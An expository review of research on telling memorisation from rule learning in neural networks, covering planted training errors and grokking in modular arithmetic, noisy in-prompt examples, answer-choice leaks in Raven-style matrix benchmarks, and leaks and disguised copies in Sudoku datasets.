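A language model can complete a training passage correctly without having memorised it. Suppose the passage is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12. A model that has stored it will continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 and 12, but so will a model that has never seen the passage and adds 2 each time. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, call the second case reconstruction. They took the passages that the Pythia family of language models could reproduce exactly and put those that only repeat a phrase or count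 upwards in a separate category. The largest model had about 170 times as many weights as the smallest but reconstructed hardly any more passages, presumably because even the smallest could count and repeat.

A planted error can distinguish a model that follows a rule from one that recalls its training data. If the training passage is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14, 16 and the prompt is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, a model that follows the rule gives 12 and a model that recalls the passage gives 11. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on sequences like this. In one experiment, each number was a fixed multiple of the one before, modulo 20,134. They took 1,000 of the sequences that multiply by 7 and changed some entries by 1. After training, they prompted the model with the clean first half of each altered sequence, and it reproduced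 the altered second half exactly 34.7% of the time. On new, clean sequences it got 97.0% of the symbols right, so it had learned to continue such sequences and had also memorised many of the altered ones.

The 34.7% probably underestimates what the model had stored. A single slip in 50 symbols counted as a failure to recall, and some of the planted errors were in the first half, so the clean prompt did not always match the text the model had trained on. The model did not need the stored errors to continue the clean sequences, because five more passes through the training data with the altered sequences removed reduced recall to zero and left accuracy at 97.0%.

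### Modular addition with wrong answers

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With modulus 97, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. The numbers from 0 to 96 form 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs, few enough to test a network on every pair. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it cannot use the digits and must learn from the sums how the numbers are related.

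Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on this task after giving some of the training pairs random answers. In their main example, they trained on half the pairs, about 4,704, and held out the other half. They gave random answers to 35% of the training pairs, about 1,646. The table shows what four idealised solvers would score. Scores of 1% are due to chance, since a random answer is right one time in 97.

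| Solver | Held-out pairs: correct sum | Planted pairs: planted answer | Planted pairs: correct sum | All training pairs: answer given in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the rule, stores nothing | 100% | 1% | 100% | 65% |
| Stores every training pair | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Stores every pair and knows that order does not matter | 33% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Finds the rule and stores the exceptions | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

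The experiment needs held-out pairs to test whether a network has found the rule and planted pairs to test whether it has stored the planted answers, because a network can do both. A moderate score on held-out pairs is weak evidence of the rule, since the third solver can get one by looking up the same two numbers in reverse order. For 50 + 60, it looks up 60 + 50. The reversed pair is in the training set about half the time and has the correct answer in 65% of those cases, so this solver cannot score anywhere near 100%.

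With nothing to discourage memorisation, the network behaved like the last solver in the table, scoring nearly perfectly on both the held-out and the training pairs. Doshi and colleagues then added weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. With moderate weight decay, the network reproduced only some of the planted answers. With more, it behaved like the first solver and gave the correct sum even where its training data had a wrong one, so its training accuracy settled near 65%. With even more, it learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

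Doshi and colleagues classified their networks by overall training accuracy, which is a crude measure. They counted a network as having memorised the planted answers if it scored at least 90% on the training pairs. With 35% of the answers planted, a network that gets all the others right can reach 90% by reproducing only 71% of the planted ones. With 10% planted, a network that follows the rule and has memorised none of the planted answers also scores 90%. Scoring the planted pairs separately avoids this problem, and they did this in a further experiment that deleted parts of a network.

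Doshi and colleagues tested a network that had both found the rule for modular addition and memorised the planted wrong answers. In networks that can do modular addition, the weights of many neurons rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number increases. The team ranked the network's 500 neurons by how regular this wave was and deleted them one at a time. When they deleted the least regular neurons first, the network lost the planted answers but still got the held-out pairs right. When they deleted the most regular first, it got the held-out pairs wrong but kept the planted answers. The network must therefore have held the rule and the planted answers in largely separate neurons.

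### Grokking

A network may find the rule long after it has memorised its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this late jump in held-out accuracy "grokking". They trained a small transformer on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on held-out pairs barely improved before 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. A researcher who tested the network at 10,000 steps would have been right that it had memorised its training pairs, but wrong to conclude that this kind of network cannot learn the rule. For some more complicated formulas, held-out accuracy did not jump in the time allowed, even when the network trained on 95% of the table.

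*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out what a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 computes. The network represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other. For inputs a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for a few frequencies k. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

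One value of k is not enough. With k = 1, the correct sum scores 1 and the next number up scores 0.998, too close to be useful. With k = 35, the next number scores −0.37. The network adds the scores for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct sum would score 5 and the next number about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed the others, it improved slightly. These removals are better evidence of a rule than any test score because they show how the network gets its answers.

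They also followed the mechanism through training and found that it grew gradually while held-out accuracy was still low. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the mechanism. A wrong answer on a held-out pair late in the plateau can therefore be a false fail, because the model may already have learned the rule.

A penalty on large weights can count against the correct LSTM for aⁿbⁿ, but weight decay helps here because one mechanism covers every pair in modular addition, while memorisation needs extra weight for each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes grokking as a competition of this kind between two mechanisms and credits the explanation to Varma and colleagues (2023). They used it to predict that a network could also "ungrok", or return to memorisation after further training on a small enough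 dataset, and then confirmed the prediction.

Results on planted errors also depend on when in training a network is tested. Doshi and colleagues found that networks with weight decay first reproduce the planted answers and then drop them. This fits an earlier result from Power and colleagues, who planted up to 3,000 wrong answers and found that all their networks reached 100% training accuracy at some point.

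### Rules that the answers hide

A network trained on enough planted errors can contain the rule and still answer wrongly. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113, with wrong answers planted in up to 80% of the training pairs. At 80%, the networks did poorly on held-out pairs. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights, the answers became almost perfect. Random errors do not follow any other rule, which may be why the correct fifth of the data was enough.

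Most of the rule must have come from training, because the filter works only if the waves in each neuron are correctly aligned with one another, and nothing in an untrained network would align them. The filter may still have supplied part of the rule, since Liu and Lu designed it knowing what a solution looks like, and a method that used no knowledge of the task recovered less.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ordinary four-digit addition with wrong answers planted in 5% of the training sums. For example, the answer to 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485. The model learned the rule before it memorised the errors. After 4,000 steps it gave the correct answer to nearly all the sums with planted errors, although it had never seen those correct answers. It switched to the planted answers only later.

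Even then, the correct answer was partly present inside the model. In its middle layers, Du and colleagues could read off the correct first digit for about half the planted items, and the planted digit for only about a tenth. By the last layer, the planted digit had replaced the correct one in almost every case. This is weaker evidence of addition than it appears, because the first digit of a sum depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers, so a model could get it right without carrying out the whole sum.

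### Wrong examples in a prompt

Outsiders cannot plant errors in the training data of a commercial language model, but they can put wrong examples in its prompt. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a test called Robust Rule Induction. The model sees ten examples of inputs and outputs, with a warning that some may be wrong, and has to write the rule as a short computer program. The researchers run the program on ten new inputs and count the task as solved only if all ten outputs are right. The tasks are addition in base 7, 8 or 9, operations on lists of numbers, and simple ciphers such as the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

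The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when the models had to write the program immediately, without working.

| Task and model | No wrong examples | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher, GPT-4o | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| Caesar cipher, DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| List operations, GPT-4o | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| List operations, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |

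Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly match familiar patterns instead of inducing rules. But accuracy could also drop because the wrong examples create reasonable doubt about what the rule is. Suppose nine examples delete the second number in a list and the tenth leaves the list unchanged. The tenth may be an error, or the rule may have a condition, such as leaving alone any list that starts with 7. The condition takes about as many words to state as the exception, so neither explanation has a clearly shorter description. Each wrong example also replaces a correct one, so three errors leave only seven correct examples. Testing the models on those seven alone would show how much of the drop comes from having less evidence, but the main results do not include this comparison.

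The largest drop in the table was DeepSeek-V3's on Caesar ciphers. With one wrong example, it solved 24.3% of them when it had to answer immediately, but 80.5% when it could reason step by step first, 4 points below its score with clean examples. So most of its failures when answering immediately were false fails caused by the test format.

Li and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of tasks on which a model had the same result with and without wrong examples. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, solved 65 of 100 tasks with the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet, in each condition. But with the wrong examples it lost 15 tasks it had solved without them and gained 15 others. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of instability under noise. However, all 100 tasks have the same rule and differ only in their words, and a model may succeed on one run and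 fail on the next even when the examples are the same. Their main results do not show how often two runs without wrong examples agree, so it is unclear how many of the 30 changes the wrong examples caused. The evidence from list operations is clearer, since the same model lost 25 tasks and gained 6, a split that chance alone would produce about one time in a thousand.

Prompts without errors give better evidence of pattern-matching. With clean examples and the best method that Li and colleagues tried, GPT-4o solved 45% of the base-8 tasks, but only 21% in base 9 and 6% in base 7. The procedure is the same in all three bases, so difficulty cannot explain the gap, but familiarity might, because programmers often use base 8. GPT-4o sometimes described base-7 and base-9 sums as base 8. The examples ruled this out because every sum involved a carry, which gives a different result in each base.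 For example, 25 + 16 is 44 in base 7, 43 in base 8 and 42 in base 9.

At other times GPT-4o described the sums as decimal sums with a constant added, a shortcut that often works. In base 7, adding 3 to the decimal sum gives the right answer whenever only the units carry. For example, 14 + 5 is 19 in decimal and 22 in base 7. The shortcut fails when the tens also carry, as in 45 + 36, which is 81 in decimal and 114 in base 7, a difference of 33. If a prompt's examples carried only in the units, they would fit both the shortcut and the rule.

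Wrong examples do less harm when there are many correct ones to contradict them. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models between 64 and 1,024 examples of functions taken from beginners' programming exercises. Accuracy fell only slightly as long as fewer than one example in eight was wrong. This suggests that the drop with ten examples is partly due to a shortage of evidence. It is less clear that the models were identifying the wrong examples, because telling them exactly how many were wrong generally made no difference, although that number should help a careful solver, especially when most of the examples are wrong.

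No one appears to have replicated Robust Rule Induction on newer models. The newest model Li and colleagues tested was DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested GPT-5 on arithmetic with altered rules, but with only correct examples in the prompt. Accuracy started at about 20%, the share of questions on which ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer, and rose until there were about 32 examples. If other tasks need as many, ten examples may be too few for even a strong model to find the rule, let alone to tell which of the examples are wrong.

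## Raven-style matrices whose answer choices gave the answer away

A Raven matrix usually comes with a list of possible answers, whereas in most of the tests so far the solver judges a string or produces its own answer. A badly constructed list can reveal which answer is right. In the best-known case, a network scored above 90% without seeing the matrices.

### How a program makes a matrix

The psychologist John Raven introduced the matrix test in 1936. The solver sees a 3 × 3 grid of panels with the last one missing, works out how the panels change along the rows or columns, and picks the missing panel, usually from eight choices. In this example, each panel contains one figure.

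| First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|
| Small black triangle | Medium black circle | Large black square |
| Small white square | Medium white triangle | Large white circle |
| Small grey circle | Medium grey square | ? |

Along each row the size goes up one step, the colour stays the same, and the triangle, circle and square each appear once. The missing panel is therefore a large grey triangle.

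Raven designed his matrices by hand, but neural networks need thousands of training examples, so researchers write programs to generate matrices. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of 1.4 million matrices called Procedurally Generated Matrices, or PGM. Each rule combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" makes the shade of the shapes increase step by step. For each matrix, the program picks one to four of the 29 workable combinations, chooses values that obey them, and either fixes the other attributes or varies them at random as a distraction.

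RAVEN (Zhang et al., 2019) has seven layouts, such as a single central figure or one figure inside another. As *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) explains, its rules always run along rows and cover every attribute except two, which serve as distractions. An attribute can stay constant, progress in steps, take the same three values in each row in any order, or follow arithmetic, where the third panel's value is the sum or difference of the first two.

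### New rules and new values in PGM

Barrett and colleagues built eight versions of PGM, seven of which left something out of the training set. They tested their best network, WReN, which compares panels in pairs. The table gives its accuracy on new matrices like those it trained on and on matrices containing what was left out. The last column gives the accuracy of a network that saw only the eight answer choices. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

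| What was new in the test | Familiar kind | Test | Choices only, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Values between those in training | 79.0% | 64.4% | 18.4% |
| Pairs of rules | 63.9% | 41.9% | 15.0% |
| Pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% | 12.7% |
| Single rules | 63.4% | 19.0% | 11.6% |
| Any rule about types of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
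| Values beyond those in training | 69.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

In the last version, sizes and colours came from the lower half of their range in training and from the upper half in the test. Accuracy fell by 52 points, to about 3 points above that of the network that could not see the matrix. This could be a false fail. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have been unable to perceive values it had not seen in training, in which case it could not have applied a rule to them.

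The failure on the colour of shapes may have a different cause. In training, this colour never followed a rule, and in many matrices it varied at random, so it was reasonable for a network to learn to ignore it.

Later networks did much better on familiar matrices but not on extrapolation. In *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) report that one network, MLRN, scored 98.0% when the test matrices introduced nothing new and 14.9% when they used values beyond those in training. They also note that fewer than half of the published methods had been tested on any version except the easiest.

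### Eight choices with one centre

RAVEN's program made each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the right answer. This was meant to make the test strict, since a solver that missed any rule could not rule out every wrong choice. But it also made all seven wrong choices variations on the right one. The table shows one set of choices for the matrix above and a second set made by the method of I-RAVEN, the repaired version. It also lists the number of attributes each choice shares with the other seven. For example, a large grey square shares two attributes with a large grey triangle and one with a small grey triangle.

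| Choice | RAVEN's method | Shared | I-RAVEN's method | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | Large grey triangle | **14** | Large grey triangle | 9 |
| B | Large grey square | 10 | Large grey square | 9 |
| C | Large grey circle | 10 | Small grey triangle | 9 |
| D | Large grey pentagon | 10 | Large black triangle | 9 |
| E | Small grey triangle | 9 | Small grey square | 9 |
| F | Medium grey triangle | 9 | Large black square | 9 |
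| G | Large black triangle | 9 | Small black triangle | 9 |
| H | Large white triangle | 9 | Small black square | 9 |

In the first set, six choices are large, six are grey and five are triangles, and no other size, colour or shape appears more than once. A solver who takes the most common value of each attribute gets the large grey triangle without looking at the matrix. This works for any set made this way, unless the wrong choices all change the same attribute.

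I-RAVEN's program picks three attributes and one alternative value for each, then uses all 2 × 2 × 2 combinations as the answer choices. Each value appears in four of the eight choices, so no choice stands out.

Hu and others tested the shortcut by training networks on only the eight answer choices. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report these results alongside those of similar networks that were also given the matrix.

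| Network | What it saw | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Choices only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| ResNet | Matrix and choices | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| CoPINet | Choices only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| CoPINet | Matrix and choices | 91.4% | 46.1% |

On RAVEN, both networks did better when they could not see the matrix. CoPINet's 91.4% with the matrix had looked superhuman, since people averaged 84.4%, but it scored 94.2% from the answer choices alone. Suppose a network that has found the rules answers 95% of items correctly. A correct answer on RAVEN then multiplies the odds that a network has found the rules, rather than used the choices as CoPINet did, by 95/94.2, or 1.01. On I-RAVEN, where CoPINet scored 14.2% from the choices alone, the factor is 95/14.2, or 6.7.

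A slight leak may remain in I-RAVEN. CoPINet scored 14.2% when it saw only the choices, while guessing on 14,000 test items would rarely give more than about 13.1%. Even with the combinations balanced, some values can be more common in right answers than in wrong ones across the dataset. RAVEN-FAIR, a repair by Benny and others, leaks a little more. Its program starts with the right answer and adds each new choice by changing an attribute of a randomly chosen member of the set. Because the right answer comes first, it tends to have more near-copies than later choices do. A ResNet that saw only the choices scored 17.2%.

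I-RAVEN is fairer to a solver that uses the matrix, but it also gives more credit for finding only some of the rules. In the I-RAVEN set above, a solver that finds only the colour rule can eliminate four choices, and one that finds two of the three rules can eliminate six and guess correctly half the time. In the RAVEN set, the colour rule eliminates only two choices. A network called SCL reached 95.0% on I-RAVEN, so the earlier networks' low scores did not mean that the task was beyond neural networks.

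*TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) still uses the original method. In its Raven task, each of the four wrong choices changes one attribute of the right answer (shape, colour, rotation or count). If each wrong choice changes a different attribute, the right value of every attribute appears in four of the five choices, so the most common values again give the answer. TACIT can also be run without choices, which avoids the problem because the model has to draw the missing panel.

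### Withholding what the rule needs

The check that exposed RAVEN is cheap. The rule can be found only from the panels of the matrix, so a solver that cannot see them should do no better than chance. Barrett and colleagues had run this control on PGM a year before RAVEN appeared, and their network's 22.4% revealed a smaller leak. (Visual Sudoku had a leak too, through its labels.)

A low score in this control is reassuring only if the solver was good at finding clues in the answer choices. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model the ten answer choices for each question in MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, but not the question itself. The model scored 23% with prompting alone and 41% after training on such choices. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions involve pictures, a trained model scored 51%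 without the picture or the question. Guessing would score about 10% on either test.

Repairing the way answer choices are made is more reliable than deleting the items that leak. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 four-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the choices alone. On the remaining questions, again with only the choices shown, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Legal choices can leak through their content, because a model that knows the law may recognise the one true statement. The shapes in a matrix puzzle carry no such information, so a program can balance the answer choices without knowing which model will take the test.

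Even when the answer choices leak the answer, a given model may not use the leak. Training on thousands of RAVEN items rewards a network for finding the shortcut, whereas a general language model may see such items without feedback. This matters for *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which took its 140 picture matrices from the original RAVEN. The models did worse on these than on matrices written as text. If they did use the shortcut, they were worse at reading the pictures than their scores suggest.

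### Choosing an answer or producing one

Removing the answer choices prevents them from giving the answer away and makes a lucky guess unlikely. Chandak and colleagues compared multiple-choice and freely written answers on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. In 85% of the cases where the two marks disagreed, the multiple-choice answer was marked correct and the written answer was marked wrong.

Language models can take Raven's test as text. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how Webb and others replaced each figure with digits for its type, size and colour, and found that models could consistently pick the right completion. Haznitrama and colleagues used 200 matrices made of letters and symbols, and asked models both to choose an answer and to write one. Their program stores the rule for each matrix, so it can check any string a model writes.

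| Solver | Choosing from eight | Producing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| People (nine per format) | 43.0% | 44.4% |

With 200 items, each model's score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so GPT-5's gain may be due to chance. The other two models' losses of 17.5 and 13.5 points are harder to attribute to chance. Those models may have used the choices to eliminate wrong answers, or they may have found the rules and then failed to write out the result. Models did sometimes identify the right rule for each attribute and still write a string that broke the pattern.

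Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast took the test with step-by-step reasoning turned off, because long reasoning had used up their output limits. In a separate comparison of four models, turning reasoning off improved accuracy with answer choices but had no consistent effect without them. Haznitrama and colleagues think wrong choices mislead a model that reasons at length. If so, multiple choice can produce false fails as well as false passes. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

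Some models can also produce the answer as a picture. In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025), OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 did well on progressions of shape and number but had trouble with rotations and combinations of rules.

### Counting copied rows

A model that produces its own answer may still be copying. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, trained networks on matrices written as whole numbers, with 4,000 examples of each rule, and had them generate complete new matrices. One network was a medium-sized GPT-2-style model, which writes a matrix one figure at a time. Others were diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a whole matrix.

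All three rows followed the same rule in 34.6% of the GPT-2-style model's matrices and in 70.9% of the best diffusion model's. Of the GPT-2-style model's rows, 14.9% were exact copies of rows in its training data. Every training row follows a rule, so a copied row always looks like a success. A diffusion model of similar design copied no complete row in 800,000 matrices.

The researchers rounded the diffusion models' output to whole numbers, which gave the models one advantage by hiding small errors. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025) found that diffusion models rarely broke coarse rules about an image's features but seldom satisfied exact ones.

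Some output will match the training data by chance, so Wang and colleagues also compared it with a second set of matrices that the models had never seen. About a third of the individual panels from the diffusion model had appeared in training, but a similar share matched the unseen set, so this was not evidence of copying. For the GPT-2-style model, the two rates were about equal for the first 250,000 training steps, but after that the output matched the training data more often, so chance explains only part of the 14.9%.

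*The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) uses a simpler rule, so one can calculate the expected overlap, the share of a model's output that matches training images. Each image has 36 black or white cells, divided into groups that must each contain an even number of black cells. With groups of two, 2¹⁸ = 262,144 images obey the rule. A training set of 65,536 covers a quarter of them, so a perfect model that copied nothing would still reproduce a training image 25% of the time. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) corrects for this by treating the output as a mixture of copies and fair samples. If a share c of the output is copied and the training set covers a share f of all valid items, the expected overlap is c + (1 − c)f. With f at 25%, an overlap of 40% means the model copied 20% of its output.

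The amount of copying also depends on how long the model has trained. With groups of three and 4,096 training images, Wang, Finn and Liu's diffusion model obeyed the rule after about 10,000 steps. By their fitted formula, it would start to reproduce its training images after about 460,000 steps. In the first grokking experiments, by contrast, the networks memorised their training data before they learned the rule.

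The ranking changed when the 2024 networks had to complete a new matrix instead of inventing one. The GPT-2-style model completed 62.4% correctly, against 45.2% for a diffusion model. The same diffusion model scored 26.1% with a simpler method of fitting the missing panel to the other eight. Its weights were identical in both tests, so the 19-point difference came from the method of generating the answer.

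## Sudoku: learning constraints from solved puzzles

All ordinary Sudokus share the same rules, unlike Raven matrices, which each have their own. The solver sees a partly filled 9 × 9 grid and has to complete it so that each row, column and marked 3 × 3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A proper puzzle has only one solution. The solver writes the whole grid, so there are no answer choices that could leak the solution.

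Sudoku tests induction only if the solver has to work out the constraints from solved examples. A language model that gets the rules in its prompt, or has read them many times in training, is doing deduction instead, as in RELIC.

### Constraints, search and habits

Learning Sudoku's constraints from solved grids is easier than it looks. Each of the 81 cells shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so the constraints amount to 810 pairs of cells that must hold different digits. The other 2,430 pairs may match, and each has at least a one-in-nine chance of matching in a randomly chosen solved grid. A program could find the constraints by listing the pairs that never match in the grids it has seen. After 100 such grids, the chance that its list would wrongly include any of the other pairs is about 1%.

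Applying the constraints is harder. A solver can fill any cell that has only one possible digit left, but in a difficult puzzle it soon runs out of such cells. It then has to guess a digit, follow the consequences and go back if they lead to a contradiction. A network might also learn heuristics that happen to work on puzzles like those in its training set, without learning the constraints or a search procedure.

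| Solver | One blank cell | Easy puzzle | Puzzle that needs guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints and searches systematically | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it |
| Knows the constraints but fills only forced cells | Solves it | Solves it | Gets stuck |
| Has heuristics that suit hard training puzzles | May fail | May fail | May solve it |

Easy puzzles cannot separate the first two solvers. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that elementary techniques are enough to solve the puzzles in the most widely used dataset. Wang and Li's team measure a puzzle's difficulty by counting how often a good solving program has to take back a guess.

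A wrong answer may also have little to do with the constraints. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) describes a transformer that sometimes made its first mistake by attempting a hard cell when an easy one was available, which is a failure of search. Language models can also break a constraint they have learned. In an example from *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a solution with two 2s in column 6, along with a statement that all rows, columns and boxes were valid.

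### Disguised copies

Swapping all the 3s with all the 7s in a Sudoku gives another valid Sudoku. So does swapping two rows that pass through the same boxes. The table shows both kinds of swap on a 4 × 4 grid, which has 2 × 2 boxes.

| | Original | Digits relabelled | Top two rows also swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 3 1 4 2 | 4 2 3 1 |
| Row 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 4 2 3 1 | 3 1 4 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 1 3 2 4 | 1 3 2 4 |
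| Row 4 | 4 3 2 1 | 2 4 1 3 | 2 4 1 3 |

The last grid is a transformed version of the original, but the two match in 4 of 16 cells, as many as expected by chance.

The digits in a 9 × 9 grid can be relabelled in 9! ways. The three horizontal bands of boxes can go in any of 3! = 6 orders, as can the three vertical bands, the three rows within each horizontal band and the three columns within each vertical band. That makes eight independent choices of six orders, or 6⁸ arrangements. Reflecting the grid across its diagonal doubles the total. One grid can therefore have as many as 9! × 6⁸ × 2 equivalents, about 1.2 trillion, and a search for identical puzzles would miss nearly all of them.

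To prevent this leak, a tester can reduce each puzzle to a standard form. A program goes through all 6⁸ × 2 = 3,359,232 arrangements of the rows and columns, renumbers the digits in each by order of first appearance, and keeps the version that comes first in numerical order. Two puzzles with the same standard form are equivalent and belong on the same side of the split. For a stricter split, the tester can also compare the solved grids, because different sets of clues can lead to the same solution.

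Researchers often shuffle puzzles to get more training data, and they must do this after splitting them into training and test sets. If they first made 1,000 shuffled versions of each puzzle and then held out a random tenth of all the versions, a typical test puzzle would have about 900 other versions of itself in the training set.

Disguised copies matter most when the solver can recognise them as copies. A network that treats each digit as an unrelated symbol may gain little from a single copy, but training on many shuffled versions makes it easier for the network to exploit a copy.

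### SATNet and the leaked labels

SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and three others introduced in 2019, is a network layer that learns logical conditions from examples, so it can be trained on Sudoku without being given the rules. For Sudoku it has 729 true-or-false variables, one for each possible digit in each cell. Training adjusts a set of conditions linking these variables, and the layer then searches for values that satisfy as many conditions as possible.

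After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. In a second version, the puzzles were pictures of handwritten digits. A standard image network read the pictures and passed its results to SATNet, and the combination solved 63.2%. This was impressive, because even if trained separately on labelled digits, the image network would have read every clue correctly in only about 75% of puzzles. The combined system appeared to have learned both to read digits and to play Sudoku from solved puzzles alone.

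SATNet had received labels for the digits. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) traced the leak to the original training code, which scored the output by comparing all 81 cells with the solution, including those already filled in. If a clue was a picture of a 7, this comparison gave the image network the label 7.

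The remedy was to score only the blank cells. Chang and colleagues ran each version ten times with different random starting weights.

| Average test accuracy | Original scoring | Blank cells only |
|---|---|---|
| Digits as symbols | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Digits as pictures | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The 11.9% is far below the original 63.2% because eight of the ten runs failed completely, even with the leaked labels. The published score therefore also depended on a favourable start.

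This leak was less damaging than the one in RAVEN, where a network could get the right answer without looking at the matrix. The leaked labels identified the clues but not the missing digits, so SATNet still had to learn the constraints to fill the blanks. The 0% is a false fail if taken as a test of Sudoku, since SATNet learned the constraints when given symbols. It failed because it could not learn to read the digits at the same time. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, later overcame this by first training the system on the pictures without labels, after which it learned picture Sudoku with no leak.

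### Small networks on hard puzzles

Wang and colleagues wanted puzzles that need substantial search. In their dataset, Sudoku-Extreme, the solving program has to take back an average of 22 guesses per puzzle. They split the collection so that no test puzzle is equivalent to a training puzzle, then kept only 1,000 puzzles for training.

Their network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model or HRM, has 27 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models. It passes the puzzle and an internal state through the same layers again and again, for up to 16 rounds, and outputs all 81 cells at once. In training it sees only puzzles and solutions. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, is a simpler design that Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built with a single two-layer network. It keeps a current answer alongside its internal state and revises both. (A version of TRM also scored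 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*.)

| Network | Weights | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million | 87.4% |

The test set has about 423,000 puzzles, so a network cannot have reached these scores by storing 1,000 solutions. But the researchers shuffled each training puzzle 1,000 times, so the network learned from about a million grids rather than 1,000. The shuffling also showed it that digits are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues mention near-perfect accuracy in their abstract, but that result comes from HRMs trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

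HRM's repeated passes seem to matter more than its hierarchy. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a transformer of the same size that also makes repeated passes but has no hierarchy. At its best point in training, the transformer solved 51.4% of 500 held-out puzzles.

The TRM without attention may have an advantage specific to Sudoku. It has separate weights for each pair of positions, so it can directly store which cells must differ. The same design scored 0% on 30 × 30 mazes, while the version with attention scored 85.3%.

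Later variants have nearly solved the benchmark. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists scores of 97%, 98.75% and 99.90% for other small networks.

### Grids with one blank cell

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested HRM on complete grids with one row or a single cell blanked out, which are much easier than the puzzles it was trained on. HRM often found the solution within the first few rounds and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. On some grids with a single blank, it was wrong in every round. It can also overwrite the clues, because nothing in its design keeps them fixed.

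A solver that has learned the constraints may still run out of time or search badly on a hard puzzle. A puzzle with only one blank cell requires no search, because the cell's row, column and box each determine the missing digit on their own.

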